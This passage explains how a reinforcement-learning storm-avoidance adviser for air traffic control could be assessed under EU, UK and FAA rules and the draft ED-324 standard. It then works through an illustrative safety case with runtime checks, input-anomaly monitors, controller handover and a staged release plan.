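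The EU also amended the AI Act this year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the European Parliament, obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for safety components covered by EU product-safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Neither date is a simple deadline for air traffic control, because the requirements have to take effect through aviation rules. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, but software that keeps aircraft separated would almost certainly still count.

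### The scope of ED-324 / ARP6983

Regulators often let applicants meet a general rule by following an industry standard. ED-324 / ARP6983 would serve this purpose for machine learning on aircraft and in air traffic control. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents it as the first international standard of its kind.

The joint committee has existed since 2019. In August 2025 it was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, which helps to explain the delay.

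The August 2025 draft limits the first issue to supervised learning and to models that stop learning before they enter service. Both limits matter for a storm policy. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, but EUROCAE gives no date for it. EUROCAE expects a separate analysis by 30 June 2027 of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

The draft also limits how dangerous a failure may be. Aviation software has assurance levels, which require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. An applicant can't use the draft if the safety assessment requires anything stricter than level C on an aircraft, or than AL 3 or SWAL 2, the corresponding levels for ground systems. On aircraft, this excludes software whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. The committee set this limit to gain experience with machine learning where mistakes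 would do less damage.

A team might try to get around the first limit by recording millions of the policy's decisions and using supervised learning to train a second network to copy them. But the training labels would come from a policy that nobody has shown to be safe, so an authority would have good reason to ask for evidence about the original policy.

Researchers have begun to work on the missing methods. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning to reinforcement learning, and applies the adapted method to a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision. The method could give an applicant a sensible structure for a safety argument, but no aviation regulator has adopted it, and the vehicle is a much easier case than an airliner because it can stop.

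### United States: five steps, a risk matrix and monitoring

Within the FAA, the Air Traffic Organization runs air traffic control, and a separate office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, oversees its safety. The July 2026 manual that the FAA requires air traffic staff to follow sets out five phases for assessing a change:

1. **Describe the system.** For a storm policy, this would include the sectors, the instructions it can give, its data sources and who can override it.
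2. **Identify the hazards.** One might be that the policy sends two aircraft towards a closing gap, and another that the radar feed freezes.
3. **Analyse the risk.** The team decides how severe each hazard's credible effects are and how likely, given the protections that already exist.
4. **Assess the risk.** It places each hazard on a matrix of severity and likelihood.
5. **Treat the risk.** It adds safety requirements, such as a limit on traffic, and predicts the risk that will remain.

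The matrix classifies risks as low, medium or high, and the FAA doesn't allow a change that carries a high risk. In recent editions of the manual, a catastrophic outcome such as a collision between airliners is high risk unless it is extremely improbable, which means less than once in a billion flight hours. Even then, the risk stays high if a single failure can cause the collision. An autonomous policy with no independent backup would therefore be high risk, however much it had been tested in simulation.

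After approval, the team monitors the change and compares the actual risk with the predicted risk. If the risk is higher than predicted, the team has to reassess the hazard. Monitoring suits a learned policy well, because a summer of real storms can expose errors in the simulator. The team would need to choose measures that give early warning, such as how often controllers reject the policy's headings.

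According to the manual, a clean separation record isn't enough. The organization used to identify risk mainly by checking whether controllers followed the rules and kept aircraft separated, but these checks missed some risks, and operations that followed the rules sometimes introduced new ones.

These steps would apply to any new tool, but they don't tell a team how to estimate how likely a neural network is to fail. The FAA's 2024 AI safety roadmap doesn't either. It distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on industry standards. A storm policy trained in advance would count as learned AI, which is easier to assess, but the main standard the roadmap could rely on doesn't yet cover it.

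### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 when it left the EU. A provider such as NATS therefore has to notify the CAA of a change and support it with a safety assessment, much as an EU provider would. The EU's 2023 regulation on ground equipment and its AI Act are not part of UK law.

The CAA's 2024 AI strategy follows the British government's five principles for AI: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles help an applicant see which questions to prepare for, but they contain no test for a learned policy to pass.

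Passing Machine Basic Training wouldn't amount to approval. Even human trainees who pass the Basic course need further training, and then supervised experience in a particular unit, before they may control traffic alone.

### One storm policy as adviser and as controller

Suppose a policy has been trained by reinforcement learning to guide up to eight aircraft around storms in one sector. It could be used as an adviser, displaying a heading that the controller decides whether to give. It could also be used as an autonomous controller at night, sending headings straight to the aircraft with nobody checking each instruction.

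| Question | Adviser | Autonomous controller |
|---|---|---|
| EU equipment approval | Very probably a certificate | A certificate |
| EU and UK approval of the change | Must show that controllers remain at least as safe with the advice | Must show that the service is at least as safe without a controller's judgement |
| EASA level | 1 | 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Right level, but its source guidance omits reinforcement learning | Outside its levels |
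| First issue of ED-324 | Excluded by the training method | Excluded by the training method, and almost certainly by the danger of a failure |
| FAA safety assessment | The controller can count as a protection if the evidence supports it | Another independent protection must replace the controller |

The adviser's safety assessment would depend heavily on how often controllers catch bad advice. EASA warned in its September paper that placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and that people may trust a system too much or too little. Pang and colleagues' policy can turn each aircraft every 12 seconds. With eight aircraft, that could mean 40 suggestions a minute, more than any controller could check. The team would have to limit the number of suggestions before it could count the controller as a safeguard.

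It could then test the controllers in a simulator. If they reject 190 of 200 dangerous suggestions in quiet traffic, they let 5% through, so their judgement cuts the danger from bad advice by a factor of 20. If they reject only 150 in a storm, the factor falls to 4. The storm result is the one that matters, but it may overstate how well controllers catch bad advice at work. They will be looking for mistakes if one suggestion in ten is dangerous during the test, but may not be after 5,000 good suggestions in a row on the job.

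The catch rate also affects how much evidence the software needs. ED-153, a European guide to assuring ground software, sets the assurance level partly by how likely a software failure is to lead to harm. A controller who reliably catches mistakes reduces that likelihood, so the adviser might stay within ED-324's limit on danger. The first issue of ED-324 would still not cover it because of how the team trained it. The team could propose its own method to EASA, drawing on the draft guidance, but would have no precedent for how much evidence is enough.

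Nobody has an accepted way to show that an autonomous controller trained by reinforcement learning will handle the whole operating domain, or to decide how closely the simulator must match reality. EU and UK law also require air traffic controllers to hold a licence, which is based on a person's training, competence and medical fitness. Regulators would have to decide who is legally responsible for the sector when the policy is in control.

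Proposed Issue 03 begins to address oversight at Level 3. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, a person could step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system could replace the human monitor. Someone would then have to assure the oversight system too. A controller called in during a storm would need time to understand the traffic, and an aircraft at 400 knots flies more than 13 nautical miles in two minutes.

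The same post describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step for AI that clearly makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A storm adviser might qualify if trials showed that it prevented more losses of separation than it caused. The autonomous controller probably wouldn't, because its failures could lead directly to a collision.

The draft reportedly also allows applicants to collect service experience through shadow operations. This would help the adviser more than the autonomous controller, because a shadow trial tests a policy's first suggestion in each situation much better than it tests the consequences of following it.

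## Writing the safety case and releasing the policy in stages

Under any of these rules, an applicant has to connect thousands of test results to a single conclusion about safety. Applicants usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument with its evidence attached. A good safety case also shows which evidence the conclusion depends on most.

### The published argument for the London digital twin

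Goal Structuring Notation sets out an argument as a tree, with one claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Keane and colleagues use it to argue that the London digital twin is accurate enough for its purpose. They call this argument an assurance case, a broader term than safety case.

| Element | What it does | Example from the twin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | States what the whole argument must establish | The twin has enough fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses |
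| Context | Defines the terms of the claim | The intended uses are training and testing automated controllers |
| Strategy | Groups related claims into a branch | Argue about the aircraft model separately from the data |
| Property claim | States one part that someone can check | The model reproduces the range of real Boeing 737-800 descents |
| Evidence | Supports a claim with a result | The difference between simulated and recorded airspeeds |
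| Assumption | States what the reader has to accept | Airspeed is a relevant quantity to compare |
| Justification | Gives the reason for a choice | The model learns airspeed directly, and airspeed indicates distance flown |

The tree has four main branches: the recorded data, the virtual airspace built from them, the model that predicts aircraft movement, and the connection to automated agents. Each branch depends on the ones before it, since even a perfect aircraft model will put aircraft in the wrong place if the wind data are wrong. The split also lets the team tell whether an error comes from the virtual airspace or from the prediction. The team first compares replayed flights with the original records, then compares predictions with the replay.

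In the branch about agents, Keane and colleagues claim that messages between the twin and an agent arrive complete and on time, that the twin can measure an agent's performance, and that agents can show controllers their plans. They also list standards an agent should meet, such as never losing separation, but they don't use the case to show that any agent is safe or meets those standards.

The safety case is unfinished and doesn't yet cover storms. For operational use, Keane and colleagues would expect stricter accuracy thresholds, a search for failures, and measures of the worst outcomes instead of averages. Like Pepper and colleagues, they also leave open whether the twin and an agent can be assured separately, because the two may interact in ways that can't be seen by examining either one alone.

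### A worked argument for a storm adviser

Suppose a team wants its learned policy to suggest headings to the controller of one en route sector. The top claim of its safety case could be: "Within the operating domain, aircraft lose separation or enter storms no more often with the policy's advice than without it." The operating domain needs numbers that a computer can check. These are illustrative:

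- The sector contains at most eight aircraft.
- Radar echoes of 40 dBZ or more cover at most 10% of it.
- The latest nowcast is at most 6 minutes old.
- The policy suggests at most one heading per aircraft every three minutes.

The safety case should give a reason for each limit. A storm moving at 30 knots travels 3 miles in 6 minutes, which leaves 2 miles of a 5-mile margin, but in 12 minutes it travels 6 miles, which is more than the whole margin. The limit on storm coverage should come from tests. A limit of 10% would be too high for Pang and colleagues' policy, because about a quarter of aircraft entered a storm at roughly that coverage.

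Five claims support the top one:

| Name | Claim | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Simulated storms, forecasts, aircraft and pilots are close enough to real ones in this sector | Comparisons with recordings, including storm days kept out of development | Few recorded storm days |
| Advice | The policy rarely suggests a dangerous heading | Random runs and searches for failures | Events the simulator can't produce |
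| Safeguards | An automatic check and the controllers stop most of the dangerous headings | Simulator sessions with planted errors | Controllers may be more alert during a test |
| Limits | The tool stops advising when it leaves its operating domain | Tests with old nowcasts, missing aircraft and excess traffic | Conditions that nobody thought to list |
| Handover | Controllers can continue safely when the advice stops | Sessions in which the advice stops at the busiest moment | Skills may fade after months of use |

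The Safeguards claim greatly reduces how much must be shown in simulation. Suppose that once every 1,000 flight hours, the policy suggests a heading that would cause a loss of separation. The automatic check stops 95% of these headings, and controllers reject 75% of the rest. The advice then causes 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0000125 losses per flight hour, or 1.25 per 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that rate directly would take 240,000 flight hours without a loss, but showing the policy's own rate of one in 1,000 takes only 3,000.

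This is also the weakest part of the safety case, because the two safeguards may fail together. The unsafe headings that get past the check may also look safe to controllers. If controllers reject only 25% of them, the advice causes 3.75 losses of separation per 100,000 hours. If controllers working without advice have two losses in the same number of hours, the tool would fail the top claim even if it prevented both.

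The FAA manual's ranking of protections supports relying on controllers as little as possible. The manual puts removing the danger by design first, followed by safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. It adds that training alone is normally not enough.

### Checking separation with simple geometry

The automatic check can be a short conventional program. Let r be aircraft B's position relative to aircraft A, and v its relative velocity. If both aircraft fly straight, they are closest after

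t = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

and the distance between them is then |r + vt|.

Suppose the policy suggests that aircraft A fly east through a gap in a line of storms. Aircraft B is at the same level, 40 miles east and 53 miles north of A, flying south. Both fly at 400 knots. The formula shows that they will be closest after seven minutes, when they are 9.2 miles apart. If the check requires at least 8 miles, to allow for wind and late turns, it accepts the heading.

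The gap then starts to close. A's pilot asks to turn left, towards B, because the storm is solid to the right. The check correctly rejects the left turn, but by then every heading leads towards either B or the storm. The mistake was accepting the earlier heading, which left A with no alternative. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem in cars, where safety filters mainly check for immediate problems such as collisions, not whether a command leaves the rest of the mission possible. A storm check should therefore also require a second safe heading at each minute along the route, even if the cells grow faster than forecast.

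The check also needs its own source of aircraft positions. If a dense storm cell hides aircraft B from the radar and both programs use the same radar picture, neither will account for B. The FAA manual treats a shared fault like this as strictly as the failure of a single component.

A monitor can also change the policy's input instead of blocking its output. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) compared the two methods in simulations of about 65 delivery drones per run, with corrupted satellite positions. Both methods start by calculating the most dangerous positions that the errors allow. If two drones appear 150 metres apart and each position may be wrong by up to 30 metres, the drones are 90 metres apart in the worst case.

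Overriding the policy's speed changes to satisfy a geometric rule made almost no difference to the number of near mid-air collisions. Giving the policy the worst-case positions and following its decision reduced them by 90%. But the rule covered only the next second, so this result is weak evidence against a check that covers the next ten minutes. For storms, the equivalent change would be to enlarge each cell in the policy's input by the nowcast's likely error. In the example, this might close the gap on the policy's map before A turned towards it.

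### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The geometric check can't show whether the policy is operating in conditions unlike those in its training. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operating domain. Another looks for images with unusual properties, such as extreme brightness. The third looks for unusual activity inside the network.

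The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The percentages below follow from the published rates.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 20% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Unusual network activity | 20% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

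Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but the network had been right on three-quarters of the images they rejected. It was only slightly more accurate on the accepted images than on the full set. The monitor for unusual images did little better than rejecting images at random. That monitor was much more sensitive to corrupted images and rejected almost all of those with added noise, but the network was still right on 68% of those at the lowest noise level. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many images for safety-critical use.

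Another difficulty with storm policies is that the danger may not be visible in any single traffic picture. The 2025 paper *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* distinguishes situations that were rare in training from environments that respond differently to the policy's actions. Under its definitions, a sector with twelve storm cells could be an example of the first, and pilots who turn 30 seconds late an example of the second.

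Old data can also look normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several detected corrupted observations well, but delayed observations remained difficult to detect. A nowcast that stopped updating ten minutes ago is a delayed observation, but the tool can find it without a learned detector by comparing the time on the nowcast with a clock. The team should use direct checks like this for every condition it can measure, and learned detectors only for the rest.

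The limits and detectors might all miss the closing gap, because two cells 20 miles apart with normal traffic are not unusual. Testing how easily the advice changes might help. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, disturbed the inputs to an aircraft-separation policy and ran its network with random parts switched off, to allow for uncertainty in both. They report significantly better safety in simulation. A storm tool could make 20 copies of the weather picture, moving each cell slightly in each copy. If 11 copies lead to a left turn and 9 to a right turn, the tool should withhold the advice.

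### Handing back to the controller

The FAA manual gives a reason to withdraw doubtful advice early. In its examples, reporting storm information as unavailable has minimal safety impact, but missing a storm or putting it in the wrong place is a major hazard. These are baseline examples, and the impact may be worse if a controller has come to depend on the information.

A storm adviser's operating limits can cause a badly timed handover to the controller. As cells merge around a gap, storm coverage may pass the 10% limit just as aircraft A enters the gap and other pilots start asking to deviate. The tool would then stop advising when the controller has the least time to make a new plan.

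An earlier warning, at 8% coverage, would give the controller ten minutes before the 10% limit if coverage is rising by 1 percentage point every five minutes. A supervisor could use that time to open another sector or reduce arrivals. The tool should also stay off until coverage falls well below 10%, so that it doesn't switch on and off repeatedly.

Every suggested heading should also leave the aircraft safe even if no further advice follows. The London twin can check this by projecting flights forward with large allowances for uncertainty, a measure that Keane and colleagues call technical safety.

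The team can test the handover from the policy to the controller by stopping the policy's advice at the busiest moment of a simulated storm. It can then measure how long the controller takes to make a plan for every aircraft, and compare losses of separation with those of controllers who never had the advice. Published figures do not appear to exist for such handovers, or for how often controllers accept a learned policy's bad advice in storms, so the team would have to measure both itself.

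The team can check whether controllers have come to trust the advice too much by including dangerous headings in it during routine simulator training, without saying when. In some sessions, it can ask controllers to choose their own heading before they see the policy's. If they catch more errors in those sessions, the display could delay the advice to give them time to think.

Too many warnings can cause the opposite problem. The FAA manual rates a single false alert as a nuisance with minimal safety impact, but *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alerts can, over time, train operators to disregard alerts. If three-quarters of a storm tool's warnings were false, as in the runway experiment, controllers would have good reason to stop reading them.

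### Five release stages

The team can introduce the tool in stages, each exposing traffic to slightly more risk than the last. "Quiet days" here means days with one or two isolated storm cells and at most four aircraft in the sector. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Stage | Entry test | Stopping rule | Data collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The simulator matches recordings from this sector | Failures exceed the simulator's prediction | Storm incursions, blocked headings and forecast errors |
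| Shadow | No new kind of failure on 59 storm days kept out of development | The tool advises outside its domain | Data delays, and controllers' ratings of the policy's first headings |
| Advice on quiet days | Controllers rate the headings as highly as colleagues' decisions | The check accepts a heading it should have blocked | Accepted and rejected headings, with reasons, and pilots' delays |
| Advice in storms | Controllers catch 75% of planted errors at peak workload and pass the handover test | Controllers reject 18 or more of the first 200 headings | Pilots' refusals, closest distances and workload |
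| Limited authority | Two storm seasons match the predictions, and the regulator approves an independent backup | The backup or the controller's cancel button fails | All of the above, plus how quickly controllers intervene |

A policy with limited authority might send headings directly to aircraft in level flight with no traffic within 20 miles, while the human controller can still cancel those headings. The backup could follow the Simplex design, in which a simpler, verified system takes over when the main one threatens safety. In a storm, the backup can't just hold the current heading, because that may take the aircraft into a storm cell.

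Losses of separation are too rare to use in deciding when to move from one stage to the next. If the sector has 30 storm days a year, each with four hours of storms and eight aircraft in the sector, controllers would use the tool for 960 flight hours a year. A year without a loss would show only that the rate is below about one in 320 flight hours. The FAA manual recommends monitoring less severe events instead of the worst outcome.

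The table's rule for storms does this by counting rejected headings. Suppose the simulator predicts that controllers will reject 5% of them, or 10 in 200. If that is right, there will be 18 or more rejections, enough to stop the trial, only about 1% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, the rule stops the trial about 72% of the time. These percentages assume the headings are independent, so the team should spread the count over several storm days.

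A low count doesn't necessarily mean the advice is good, because controllers may have stopped checking it. The team should therefore repeat the planted-error sessions during each stage.

It also needs an accurate record of which headings controllers used. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* describes software that checks spoken instructions against procedures. On real traffic, the 2026 system scored 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. Buttons for accepting and rejecting advice would probably give a cleaner record but add some work for the controller.

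The team should agree on stopping rules before the trial. If monitoring shows more risk than predicted, the FAA manual lets the responsible manager either accept the new risk level, provided it isn't high, or reconvene the safety panel. A manager who wants the tool to succeed could keep accepting slightly worse results, so someone outside the project should have authority to stop the trial.

### Using the results to correct the simulator

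Each stage produces data that the simulator lacked. Suppose the team assumed that pilots refuse 5% of headings near storms, and gave this estimate the weight of 40 observations, equivalent to two refusals in 40 headings. During the trial, pilots refuse 30 of 200 headings. Combining the assumed and observed counts gives 32 refusals in 240, so the new estimate is 13.3%. If the original 5% was only a guess, it should count for less than 40 observations.

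The observed refusal rate may still understate how often pilots would refuse the policy's own headings, because controllers will already have rejected some of the headings that pilots were likely to refuse. The team should keep the rejected headings and ask pilots to judge them in a simulator.

The team should leave some of the observed storm days out of the simulator update, then check whether the corrected simulator predicts those days better than the old one did. The team should also rerun the earlier tests with the corrected simulator. If the predicted failure rate rises above the limit in the safety case, the tool goes back a stage.

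The logs should record distances and delays as well as alarms. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that runtime monitors typically report only whether a system broke a limit, not how likely it is to fail. A hundred flights that pass a storm by 6 miles and a hundred that pass by 20 all satisfy a 5-mile limit, but the first group should worry the team more.

### Changes that reopen the case

The tree shows which evidence a change affects:

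| Change | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|
| Retraining the policy | Advice, Safeguards, Limits and Handover |
| A new nowcast system | Simulator, Advice, Safeguards and Limits |
| Raising the limit from eight to ten aircraft | All five |
| A redesigned display | Safeguards and Handover |
| Moving to a neighbouring sector | All five |

Retraining affects the Safeguards claim even if the check and the controllers stay the same. The new policy may make fewer mistakes overall but more mistakes that look reasonable, so controllers could catch a smaller share of them. Its advice may also leave the traffic in a different state at handover. Moving to a new sector changes the routes, the usual storms, the neighbouring controllers' habits and the room aircraft have to turn.

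The twin's assurance case already works this way on a smaller scale. Keane and colleagues make a separate claim for each language model that writes test scenarios, so evidence about GPT-5 doesn't cover a replacement. According to the FAA manual, new functions in decision support tools and changes to weather products or sectors commonly need a full safety panel.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a 2026 review, describes similar arrangements outside air traffic control. One is a car safety system whose safety case, written in Goal Structuring Notation, includes a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. In other work the review covers, monitoring during use can trigger a new safety evaluation when conditions change.

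A retrained policy should start again at replay, but it may get through the stages faster than the original because the measurements of storms, pilots and forecasts in that sector remain valid until one of those also changes.
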